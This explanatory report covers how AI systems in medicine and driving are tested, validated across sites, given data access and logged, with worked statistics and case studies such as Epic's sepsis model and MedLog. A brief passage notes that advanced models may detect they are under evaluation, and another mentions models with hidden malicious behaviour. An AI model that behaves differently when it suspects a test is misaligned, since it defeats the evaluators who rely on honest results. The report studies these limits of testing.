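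The last step is to report the results, including unwelcome ones and changes to the plan. TORTUS AI did both. But the results depend on a language model's marking, and the MHRA concluded from another Airlock project that such marking is not enough on its own. TORTUS AI also keeps almost no patient data, for good privacy reasons, so outsiders can't re-mark the 580 real notes. The 20% figure is the share of notes that, before any clinician had reviewed them, might have affected a decision, so it is not a rate of harm.

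### How many tests are enough

If a system fails a fraction *p* of the time and tests are independent, it passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true failure rate were *p* or higher, the probability of passing all *n* tests would be at most (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To claim with confidence *C* that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough tests to make such a lucky run improbable, with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

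n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure, which is ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) rounded up. For a small failure rate *p*, the number is about 3/*p*. At 99% confidence, it rises to 4,603. If one test fails, reaching 95% confidence takes roughly 4,740 tests in total.

The formula helps in interpreting published results. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a test of SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions from official treatment guidelines. It produced no hallucinations in 436 questions, a clear improvement on the baseline model's 23. But this result supports only a claim that the hallucination rate is below about 0.7%, or 1 in 146, and clinicians at a busy hospital might ask that many questions in a day.

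Even that holds only if the questions were independent and typical of what clinicians ask. Ten films of one patient are closer to one test than to ten. Similarly, a system will probably pass all or fail all of a thousand simulated road crossings that differ only in the colour of the pedestrian's coat.

"95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of *p* or worse would produce such a clean run at most 5% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that this system meets the claim, but that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

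### Rare harms on the road

The number of tests needed becomes unmanageable when the harm is rare. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars, treating each mile as a test. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need twelve and a half years.

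That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars sometimes kill people, estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

| What the miles should show (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
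|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row allows a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human death rate used as the benchmark also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

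Driverless fleets have since outgrown the hundred cars in the calculation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Even with no deaths, that distance would only support a claim that the death rate is below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, which is more than twice the human rate. Waymo's fleet has grown since, so 275 million miles is no longer an unreasonable target for a commercial operator, but 8.8 billion is about seventy times the September 2025 total. Injuries and crashes are common enough that a fleet this size can provide useful evidence about them.

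These miles also came from a service already carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could drive enough miles *before* releasing the cars, and that still holds. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2016) added that the miles count only if they cover the same range and frequency of conditions that human drivers face. For example, a hundred million miles in sunny cities would provide little evidence about safety on icy country roads.

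Another post to the list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that the calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers always take precautions that give some confidence in a vehicle's safety before it is driven, so it is more realistic to work out how much the driving adds to that confidence. The post describes research that took this approach and found that strong claims are still hard to prove. The objection is fair, but it means that much of the confidence has to come from the earlier evidence, a good deal of which comes from testbeds.

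Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, and they expect some uncertainty to remain whatever developers do. A simulator can cover a billion miles quickly, but a safety claim based on those miles depends on whether they are enough like real ones.

### When a result carries over

The mix of cases is the easiest thing to correct for. In the earlier example, the X-ray reader flagged 93% of collapsed lungs in the laboratory, against a requirement of 90%. Suppose it had caught 95% on films from fixed machines and 75% on portable films, and only a tenth of the films were portable. At hospital B, where portable machines take perhaps 60% of the films, the same software would catch about 83% and fail the requirement. Anyone can do this calculation if the laboratory reports results separately for each type of film, and not just a single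 overall score.

Reweighting works only if a portable film at hospital B resembles a portable film in the laboratory. In digital pathology, where software reads images of tissue slides, the MHRA notes that the stain, scanner and image resolution can affect what a model detects. In the TORTUS tests, the simulated consultations leaned heavily towards infections, while heart conditions were the largest group in real use. The simulated patients also interrupted less, and there was less background noise.

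The most direct way to check the simulator is to run the same scenarios on a proving ground. Engineers can stage twenty of the simulated road crossings there and compare where the car stops. If it stops two metres further on than it did in the simulator, some of the thousands of simulated near misses may have been collisions on a real road. If the stopping points match, that supports using the simulator for similar crossings, but not for different conditions such as snow.

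Assessors can also write down a prediction before silent running begins. If TORTUS AI had predicted from its testbed that 10% of real notes would be out of scope, the 20% it found would have shown that the testbed was too optimistic. A mismatch is harder to explain away when the prediction was recorded beforehand. The MHRA advises developers to identify at the design stage which assumptions about users, data and clinical context may fail in practice, and to specify how they will monitor each one.

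A testbed needs reference answers to mark against, and these can be wrong. Octopath, an Airlock participant that makes software to look for cancer in tissue slides, reported at a workshop that its software found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that molecular staining supported many of the extra detections. A test that treats the pathologists' counts as correct would mark those detections as false alarms. Octopath also reported sensitivity of about 91%, with noticeable variation from week to week. It attributed the variation to changes in the patients, which suggests that a test result may not hold a few months later.

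### What supervised trials have produced

The MHRA launched the Airlock in 2024. The pilot received 40 applications, and four products completed it. The second phase received 51 applications for seven places, and three of the seven selected products went through virtual and real-world tests as well as a workshop. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock* page, a third phase focused on oversight after release opened in October 2026, and a separate scheme for AI in mental health followed in November.

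In the pilot, Philips used one language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports for testing and another to help judge their quality. MHRA warned that this is circular, because the second model may share the first one's errors and so confirm them. Another pilot project monitored 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance on the AI at one of them. Tiredness and time pressure were among the causes.

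The workshops were useful for questions that measurement could not settle. Numan, a digital health company, brought a weight-loss assistant and asked when such a product becomes a medical device. Participants gave weight to disclaimers and careful wording when discussing the question in the abstract, but they judged the concrete product mainly on what it did. Features that seemed harmless individually, such as a long memory and comments on a patient's blood results, together made the product look medical.

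An outside firm, Woodnewton, evaluated the second phase. Participants were strongly positive about the programme, but their most consistent complaint was that it should have produced clearer guidance. Technical experts thought testing needed six to twelve months, but the whole engagement had lasted only six. The evaluation covered the participants' experience and the programme's delivery, but did not measure whether the products became safer. With eleven products in two phases, there would be little to measure yet.

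AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that the foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a Singapore government agency, launched in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined whole applications, not just the models inside them.

EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports the organisers' main finding, that human experts were essential at every stage of testing, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. The pilot also informed voluntary guidelines, whose first version covered hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial attack. In July 2025, the pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance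 Sandbox* (2026). The word "sandbox" has a looser meaning here, since the scheme mainly introduces companies to testers.

The EU has also built physical test sites, called Testing and Experimentation Facilities, for healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and smart cities. The European Commission's *Support ecosystem for AI innovation in Europe* describes them as large reference sites that help companies bring fairly mature AI from the laboratory to the market. The overview gives no figures for products tested or faults found, so it does not show what difference the sites have made.

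### The EU's rules for sandboxes and real-world tests

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, which it can share with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but that summer the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and moved the deadline to 2 August 2027.

A developer who enters a sandbox agrees a plan with the authority for a limited period of development and testing before the product goes on sale. The plan includes safeguards and may include supervised tests in real conditions. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may also open an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, which are mainly those whose developer also built the general-purpose model inside them. Small and medium-sized firms get priority in the EU-level sandbox.

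Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets developers, alone or with a deployer, test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox at any time before the product goes on sale. It applies to stand-alone uses such as recruitment and to regulated products such as medical devices. The developer needs an approved test plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people taking part. A test can last six months and can be extended once for another six. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

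Cars, aircraft and some other products come under separate EU safety laws. For these products, the new *Article 60a* lets member states allow real-world testing under national frameworks, but they must first notify the Commission of these frameworks. Each framework must include a test plan agreed with the authority. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the new testing provisions began to apply.

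The timetable is tight for some developers. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the high-risk obligations for stand-alone systems, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the maker of a recruitment tool will have four months to use it before the obligations apply, which is less than the six months that experts in the Airlock found too short.

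### Cost, and systems that fit the test

Testing is harder for small firms to afford. If a specialist charges £10 to settle the diagnosis on each film, the 2,995 films that support a single claim of "below 1 in 1,000" would cost about £30,000, and an update might mean running them all again. Micro and small enterprises made up 76% of applicants to the Airlock's second phase, so they evidently want supervised help. But most applicants didn't get a place, and participants complained about the paperwork. Paperwork is harder to manage in a firm of six people than in a large company, because the person dealing with the regulator may also be writing the software.

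Any fixed test loses value as developers learn what is in it, even if they don't cheat. A team that tries fifty versions of a model and keeps the best scorer has partly selected for luck on the test cases. MHRA therefore wants the data used for regulatory assessment to be independent of the developer's own, and warns that even a national reference dataset could become outdated or miss problems in under-represented groups. Withholding the test cases from developers helps, as long as someone trustworthy holds them.

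That protection is weaker when the system may be able to detect a test. During evaluations, some advanced general-purpose models have produced text suggesting that they might be under test. Silent running may give such a model fewer clues, because the inputs are real work, but a model that acts as an agent might still detect that its actions have no effect.

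## Access to data for local and independent testing

Keeping test cases secret stops a developer from tuning its software to them, but the score still measures performance on other hospitals' patients. Hospital B needs local validation to find out how well the X-ray reader does on its own patients. An outside tester also needs films, from many hospitals and preferably from patients whose films the developer never used for training. Hospitals and archives hold this data and have good reasons to be careful with it.

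### Why results change from one site to the next

A result can change with the mix of cases or the equipment, as with the portable films, and with how common the disease is. Suppose the X-ray reader flags 90% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags 5% of all other films. At a hospital where 2% of films show a collapsed lung, about 27% of its alerts are correct. At one where only 0.5% do, about 8% are correct, and staff who get eleven false alarms for every real one may start ignoring the alerts. *Transforming sepsis management* also lists differences in clinical practice and data quality as factors that can change results.

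Hospitals and researchers also disagree about what counts as a case. For example, doctors often can't be sure that a patient has *sepsis*, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, until afterwards. Anyone testing software that predicts sepsis must first choose a definition, and the software's score depends on that choice.

### Two sepsis models

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of US hospitals installed. The model gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

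*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 when University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. The model alerted on 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), and about one alert in eight was correct.

Epic and the University of Michigan researchers measured the model's performance differently. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. A model could therefore be credited with recognising sepsis that a doctor was already treating. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of the US public health agency and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.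 One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Both the hospital and the definition changed, so these figures can't show how much each contributed to the fall to 0.63.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external validations of this first model at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best figure.

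Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, with a different algorithm that each hospital can tune on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits and stays in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it first.

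| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Alerted patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded because they began too early to score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the developer's figure, 0.83 to 0.86, held up fairly well, but the thresholds did not carry over. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. The last row matters because the model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues excluded patients whose sepsis began in that gap. If we count them as missed, Michigan's threshold caught only about 42% of all its sepsis cases.

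Like most large validations, the study relied on software to assign the diagnoses, which is a weakness. The software counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so it missed cases that nobody treated. An alert might also prompt those orders, making its own prediction look correct. Sepsis rates stayed steady after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the new model saved lives.

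They recommend that every hospital run its own check, and note that many install such tools without one. Their results support the recommendation even for a model that ranks patients well, because someone still has to choose a threshold for each site.

### How many cases one check needs

Suppose testers want to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence. The number of positive cases they need is approximately

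n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this gives 139 cases. Only films that show a collapsed lung count towards the total. If 2% of films do, hospital B will need to go through 6,950 films on average to find 139, so it should plan for somewhat more.

Suppose the hospital wants the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, such as people over 85. If collapsed lungs are equally common in that group, the hospital needs about 69,500 films in total. If hospital B takes 20,000 chest films a year, the overall check uses four months of films and the subgroup check uses three and a half years of them. The developer will probably have shipped several updates by then. A single year's films would include about 40 collapsed lungs from the group, which gives a margin of about 9 points either way. Ten hospitals of this size could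 collect the 69,500 films in four months.

Large health systems can also have too few cases to test a model precisely in each patient group. MetroHealth contributed 103,818 visits and stays to the study by Wong and colleagues, but only 30 of its Asian patients had sepsis. At a sensitivity of 60%, 30 cases give a margin of error of nearly 18 percentage points. Wong and colleagues found no group for which the model did clearly worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest, but with so few cases they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

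Somebody also has to settle the diagnosis on each film. Checking only the films that the software flagged wouldn't reveal what it missed. With a sensitivity of 90%, the X-ray reader would miss about 14 of the 139 collapsed lungs, and these would be among roughly 6,500 unflagged films. An expert who reread a random tenth of those films would expect to find one or two of them. At the £10 a film assumed earlier, labelling all 6,950 films would cost about £70,000, and the subgroup check would cost nearly £700,000. Using radiologists' existing reports would be much cheaper, but any film on which the radiologists missed a collapsed lung would then count as healthy.

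### Bringing analysts to the data

Pooling films from ten hospitals means letting outsiders learn something from patients' records. One way to limit what they learn is a *secure environment*, a locked-down computer system that analysts enter to do their work. A test of the X-ray reader might go like this:

1. The testers apply to the body that controls access, stating their purpose and who will take part.
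2. The hospitals send their films, and the body replaces patients' names with codes.
3. The analysts log in remotely and run the X-ray reader inside the environment. They can view the coded films but can't download them.
4. A member of staff checks the results, and the analysts leave with tables of numbers.

The main advantage of sharing coded records is that analysts can look at individual films, so they may notice if most of the misses come from one model of portable machine. The drawback is that a coded record can still identify someone, for example through a rare disease and a date of admission. Tables can also reveal information about individuals. If one table covers all ten hospitals and another covers nine of them, anyone with both can subtract to get the figures for the tenth, which may concern a single patient.

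The developer also has to let a copy of its model run on someone else's computers. The operator must pay for those computers and for staff to check every result, and the testers usually have to pay fees and wait.

### Sending the model to the data

*Federated evaluation* leaves the films at the hospitals. A coordinator packages the X-ray reader with a script that scores its output. Each hospital runs the package on its own computers and sends back four counts: collapsed lungs caught, collapsed lungs missed, false alarms, and films correctly not flagged. The coordinator adds up the counts from all the hospitals.

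Hospitals have to return counts because averaging their percentages can give the wrong overall rate. If the software caught 95 of 100 collapsed lungs at hospital A and 30 of 40 at hospital B, it caught 125 of 140 overall, or 89%. Averaging the two hospitals' percentages, 95% and 75%, would give 85%.

Wong and colleagues took a similar approach. Each site analysed its own patients' data, and the researchers compared the results without sharing that data. Epic's model was already running at all four sites, so the researchers did not have to install it.

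The coordinator never sees a film, so this method exposes much less about patients. Very small counts can still identify someone, and a badly written or malicious package could leak patient data through its output. A hospital should therefore run the package without an internet connection and inspect the results before sending them. The developer also has to trust ten hosts with its model instead of one.

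The main weakness is that the coordinator can't check the diagnoses. If hospital B's radiologists label films carelessly, the software will appear to fail there. The hospitals also bear most of the cost, because each needs technicians to install the package and experts to label films.

### A test set that the developer never sees

With a *withheld test set*, a trusted body holds the films, receives the model and runs the test. The developer gets a score without seeing the films, and the hospitals that supplied them don't receive the model. McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, call such bodies "evaluation authorities" and compare them to Underwriters Laboratories, which has worked on electrical safety since 1894.

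Scores alone reveal information about the test set, so a developer that submits fifty versions can still pick one that scored well by luck. If each version has a true sensitivity of 90% and they make their mistakes independently, the best will score about 95% on a test set with 139 collapsed lungs. For this reason, McGregor and Hostetler want the body to control how it releases scores. It could limit the number of submissions, round the results, or keep a second set of films for the final version.

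The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a service of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to the road map from NIST (2026), data providers submit a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it, and learn how well top models perform the task. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST publishes the scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard.

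NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, which cover quantum dots, human genome variants and public-safety events in video. Quantum dots are tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. According to NIST's *AITE Test Results*, the model in the quantum dot test receives part of a measurement image and estimates the probability that it shows two dots, one dot or none. NIST then compares these estimates with experts' labels.

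The programme launched with results from only one model, and its first phase will add very few models and tests. So far it demonstrates a procedure, and there is no evidence that it has made anyone safer. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar scores on new data and tasks. A national test set of chest films would have the same limitation. It could help hospital B choose between two products, but it could not help the hospital set the threshold for its own night shift.

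Whoever runs a withheld test set must also update it with newly labelled cases. In August 2026, NIST published a draft four-stage method for organisations that would rather design their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

### The European Health Data Space

All three arrangements depend on data holders agreeing to take part. The EU is making some of this participation a legal duty through the European Health Data Space, which it created in *Regulation 2025/327* (2025). Each member state must set up or designate at least one *health data access body* to decide who may reuse health records for purposes such as research. The permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms, such as those in AI systems and medical devices. Companies, universities and public bodies can all apply.

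The system will take years to start working. The European Commission's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* gives this timetable:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | The law enters into force |
| March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to adopt several sets of detailed rules |
| March 2029 | Reuse rules start to apply to most data, including electronic health records |
| March 2031 | Reuse rules extend to the remaining data, such as genomic data |
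| March 2035 | Countries outside the EU can apply to join the network for reuse |

Testers therefore can't rely on these rights before 2029. Even then, access will be slow. Under the European Union regulation, an access body has three months to decide on a complete application, the data holder has three months to hand over the data, and the body has another two months to make it available. That is eight months in total, or fourteen if both the body and the data holder need their three-month extensions. The body can also set a longer period for the last step. By then, the developer may have replaced the version that the testers meant to examine. But a permit can last up to ten years, so testers could ask for one long enough to cover later versions.

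Analysts must work in a secure environment and can take out only non-personal data. A large hospital can apply to become a "trusted" data holder and provide its own environment, which would keep the records closer to where they were collected. An access body can fine a data holder for each day it misses the deadline, and anyone who tries to re-identify patients risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Users must normally publish their results within 18 months, which should make it harder for a developer to hide unfavourable results.

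Data holders can't refuse access simply because records contain trade secrets. They have to identify the parts concerned and explain why they need protection, and the access body then decides what to do. It must refuse access if it can't adequately control a serious risk of infringement. A company that holds data about its own product might use this exception to resist an unwelcome test, so access for such tests will depend a lot on how sceptically the access bodies treat these claims.

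Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason. This is an important protection, but it could skew a test if, for example, very ill people opted out more often than others. The law also allows fees in proportion to the cost of providing the data, though it sets no price, and university researchers and very small firms may get discounts.

The law opens the same records for training and testing, so a developer could train a system on films that an independent tester later uses to test it. The access bodies could prevent this by setting some patients' records aside for testing only.

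### When a check is worth its cost

In the earlier example, the X-ray reader caught only about 83% of collapsed lungs at hospital B. With 400 cases a year, it would miss 28 more than if it had just met the 90% requirement. A check with 139 positive films would typically put the sensitivity between 77% and 89%, just low enough to show that it misses the requirement, though an unlucky sample might not. £70,000 seems a reasonable price for checking software that can miss a collapsed lung, provided that someone acts on the result, but it would be hard to justify for a tool that sorts appointment letters.

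Privacy is a good reason to prefer federated evaluation when counts are enough to answer the question. A secure environment makes more sense when testers need to find out why the software fails, since they may have to look at the films. Trade secrets are a weaker objection to either method, because testers only have to run a product that the developer already sells to hospitals. Auditors who want to examine a developer's internal systems are asking for much more access.

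After a bad result, the developer will want the films that its software missed, and the hospital's hardest choice may be whether to share them. Training on those films may well improve the next version, but the hospital can't then use them to test that version fairly. It could give the developer half of its labelled films and keep the rest, but this would leave only about 70 collapsed lungs for the retest and widen the margin of error from 5 points to 7.

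## Logs and metadata

Local validation can give hospital B a sensitivity figure for its own patients, but investigators need a *log* to explain why one patient with a collapsed lung waited most of a night for treatment. A log is a time-stamped record of the system's inputs, outputs and events, and of what people did with them. Much of it is *metadata*, data that describes other data or a system, such as the version of the model that produced an output.

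### One record from the night shift

Suppose a patient at hospital B has a bedside X-ray at five past two in the morning. A useful record of what followed might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Question with no answer if the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Film taken 02:05; alert sent 02:06; alert in the archive 02:14; alert opened 03:02 | Where did the delay occur? |
| Model version | 4.2.1 | Did the last update cause this, and which other hospitals run the same version? |
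| Settings | Alert threshold for a collapsed lung: 0.60 | Would a different threshold have changed the result? |
| Scanner | Portable unit 3, image software 7.0 | Do the failures come from one machine? |
| Site | Hospital B, ward 6, night shift | Do they come from one hospital, ward or shift? |
| Input reference | The film's number in the archive | What was on the film, and does the software give it the same score again? |
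| Output | Collapsed lung: 0.81 | Did the software find the problem? |
| Clinician's action | Junior doctor closed the alert at 03:03 without calling a surgeon | Did anyone act on the alert? |
| Later outcome | Second film at 07:30 confirmed a collapsed lung; chest drain at 07:50 | Was the alert correct? |

This record rules out most of the reasons a collapsed lung can go untreated at hospital B. The score was well above the threshold, so the network and the threshold setting both worked. The alert reached the archive in eight minutes, within the ten that the contract allows. It then went unopened for 48 minutes because the doctor only has to check on the hour at night. The doctor closed it a minute after opening it. A score of 0.04 would have suggested a problem with the network, a score of 0.57 a problem with the threshold, and a missing arrival time a problem with the link to the archive.

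The record doesn't include the doctor's reason for closing the alert. The doctor may never have learned what the outline on the screen meant, or may have had six sicker patients. With only these fields, the hospital could easily put all the blame on the doctor. Also recording the doctor's training and the number of patients on the shift would give investigators a fairer picture.

Outcomes are the hardest entries to fill in because they come from other systems, hours or months later. The log also has to include the films that produced no alert, because any misses will be among them.

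### MedLog

Few hospitals keep records like this. In October 2025, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, proposed a common format called MedLog. They modelled it on syslog, a protocol that computers of many makes use to record events. MedLog creates a record each time a model runs, with nine fields:

1. *Header*: the time, a unique event number, the server and the version of MedLog itself. An optional run number links the steps of a longer task.
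2. *Model instance*: the model and its version, with a reference to its documentation.
3. *User identity*: the person or program that called the model. For the X-ray reader, this would be the archive software and, if known, the radiographer who sent the film.
4. *Target identity*: the patient, or whatever else the output is about.
5. *Inputs*: the data that the model received or, for something as large as a film, a reference to it.
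6. *Internal artifacts*: optional technical detail, such as confidence estimates or a language model's intermediate reasoning.
7. *Outputs*: what the patient or clinician gets to see.
8. *Outcomes*: what staff did next and what happened to the patient, where anyone can establish the link. The record can also state how strong the link is.
9. *User feedback*: ratings and comments.

MedLog has no separate field for the scanner or the alert threshold, so a hospital would have to remember to put them somewhere else in the record.

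Software builds the record in stages, sending a first message when the model starts and later messages that add the output, outcome and feedback under the same event number. If the model crashes partway through, the incomplete record remains as evidence.

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four places:

| City | Task of the AI | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warn of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
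| Ho Chi Minh City | Predict worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extract answers from patients' notes for a report on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predict missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The most worrying discovery, from Bern, was that risk scores fell as a patient's latest blood test got older. Among records from the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average score was 0.18 when the test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that staff were worried, so a falling score could look reassuring when it only meant that the data was old. The developers had anticipated this problem and tested for it on stored data, but they found only a minor effect because their test left out the periods with missing measurements.

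The Bern log also confirmed ward doctors' complaint that alarms were frequent just after admission. Of all alarms, 16.5% came in the first hour, when staff are already at the bedside. The hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors.

In New York, patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, while the model predicted 31.7%. Only 2,122 of the 2.9 million records were for evening appointments, so an overall score would have hidden the error. In the San Diego log, a language model gave the same answer 95.4% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly, but this consistency doesn't show that the answers were correct.

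In the tetanus trial, the software created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so the log omits cases where a patient was getting worse but the model gave a low score.

The trials are good evidence that analysts can use records like MedLog's to find faults that earlier tests missed, and the hospital in Bern acted on one finding. Nobody compared wards with and without MedLog, so we don't know whether patients did better as a result.

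### Recorders in automated vehicles

Carmakers have less choice about logging than hospitals do. UN Regulation No. 157, the international rules for automated lane keeping, requires a recorder called a data storage system for automated driving. It records when the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a serious fault. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to a second and, where relevant, a reason. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version. The recorder must resist tampering, and its data must survive a crash of a specified severity.

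New cars in the EU also need an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash.

These recorders mainly help establish whether the person or the software was driving. For the crash in Tempe, such a recorder would have shown that the automation was on and that the driver didn't take over. It would not have shown the software switching between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle", which investigators needed to know to understand the failure. MedLog could hold such detail under internal artifacts, but both that field and MedLog itself are optional. The vehicle rules are a better guide to the minimum a hospital should record, because they guarantee a few facts from every car, though MedLog is more useful for finding out why a model went wrong.

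### From an output back to its ingredients

A developer could change a model file without changing its version label, such as "Version 4.2.1", so it is safer to log the file's *hash*. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the log holds the model file's hash, investigators can check that they have the model that read the film.

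A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. For AI, it also covers the model file, the training data, the settings and often the hardware. If the developer learned that 3,000 of its training X-rays had the wrong labels, it could use the bills of materials to find the versions trained on them, and the ten hospitals' logs to find the patients whose X-rays those versions had read. Without both records, the developer would have to warn everybody or guess who was affected.

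In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested a system that automatically writes AIBOMs, which list an AI system's components. The system was designed for secure research environments, and one test case was a model that predicts cancer outcomes. Software recorded the components before, during and after each analysis, then signed the list and attached a hash of the results.

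The main test was whether other people could rebuild the same software from the list. Across four environments, the rebuilt software matched the original with 98.7% fidelity. Most of the difference came from operating-system libraries missing from the list. The system also checked 17 workflows for components with known security flaws. About 96% of the flaws it reported were real, and it found about 91% of the flaws present. It missed some because nobody had documented the component. Analysts' time per check fell from 110 minutes to 41.

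These good results come from controlled tests and replays. Radanliev and colleagues say that legal and contractual limits make it hard to run such comparisons across live institutions. A bill of materials also omits any component that the software generating it fails to detect, and existing tools often produce different lists from the same files.

Someone could also attach an accurate list to the wrong model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks signed claims against the hash of the model file before admitting the model to an organisation's systems. If the evidence is incomplete, the gate quarantines the model. The design has no results so far, and it would not catch every model with hidden malicious behaviour, because such a model's signatures could all be genuine.

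For systems that look things up, the list also has to include the reference documents. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a hypothetical advice chatbot whose owner rebuilds its document index three weeks after launch. The share of answers with invented content rises from 4% to 9%, although the model file hasn't changed. A log that recorded only the model's version would show nothing that could explain the rise.

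### Which test results survive an update

The same metadata can save a lot of retesting, because many updates affect only some of the results. For the X-ray reader, the decisions might go like this:

| Change | Laboratory test on 4,000 films | Mock night shift | Local validation at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on the alert screen | Still holds | Run again | Still holds |
| Lower alert threshold | Recalculate from the stored scores | Run again, because staff will get more alerts | Recalculate from the stored scores |
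| Retrained network | Run again | Holds if the number and mix of alerts stay similar | Run again |
| New portable machines at hospital B | Still holds | Still holds | Run again |

The software stays the same in the last row, which is why the hospital's own metadata matters as much as the developer's.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, turn this reasoning into exact conditions. An old result can stand in for a new test if:

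- the result was a pass and hasn't expired;
- an authorised tester signed it;
- the rules for the test and the intended use are the same as before;
- every input on the test's list has the same hash as before.

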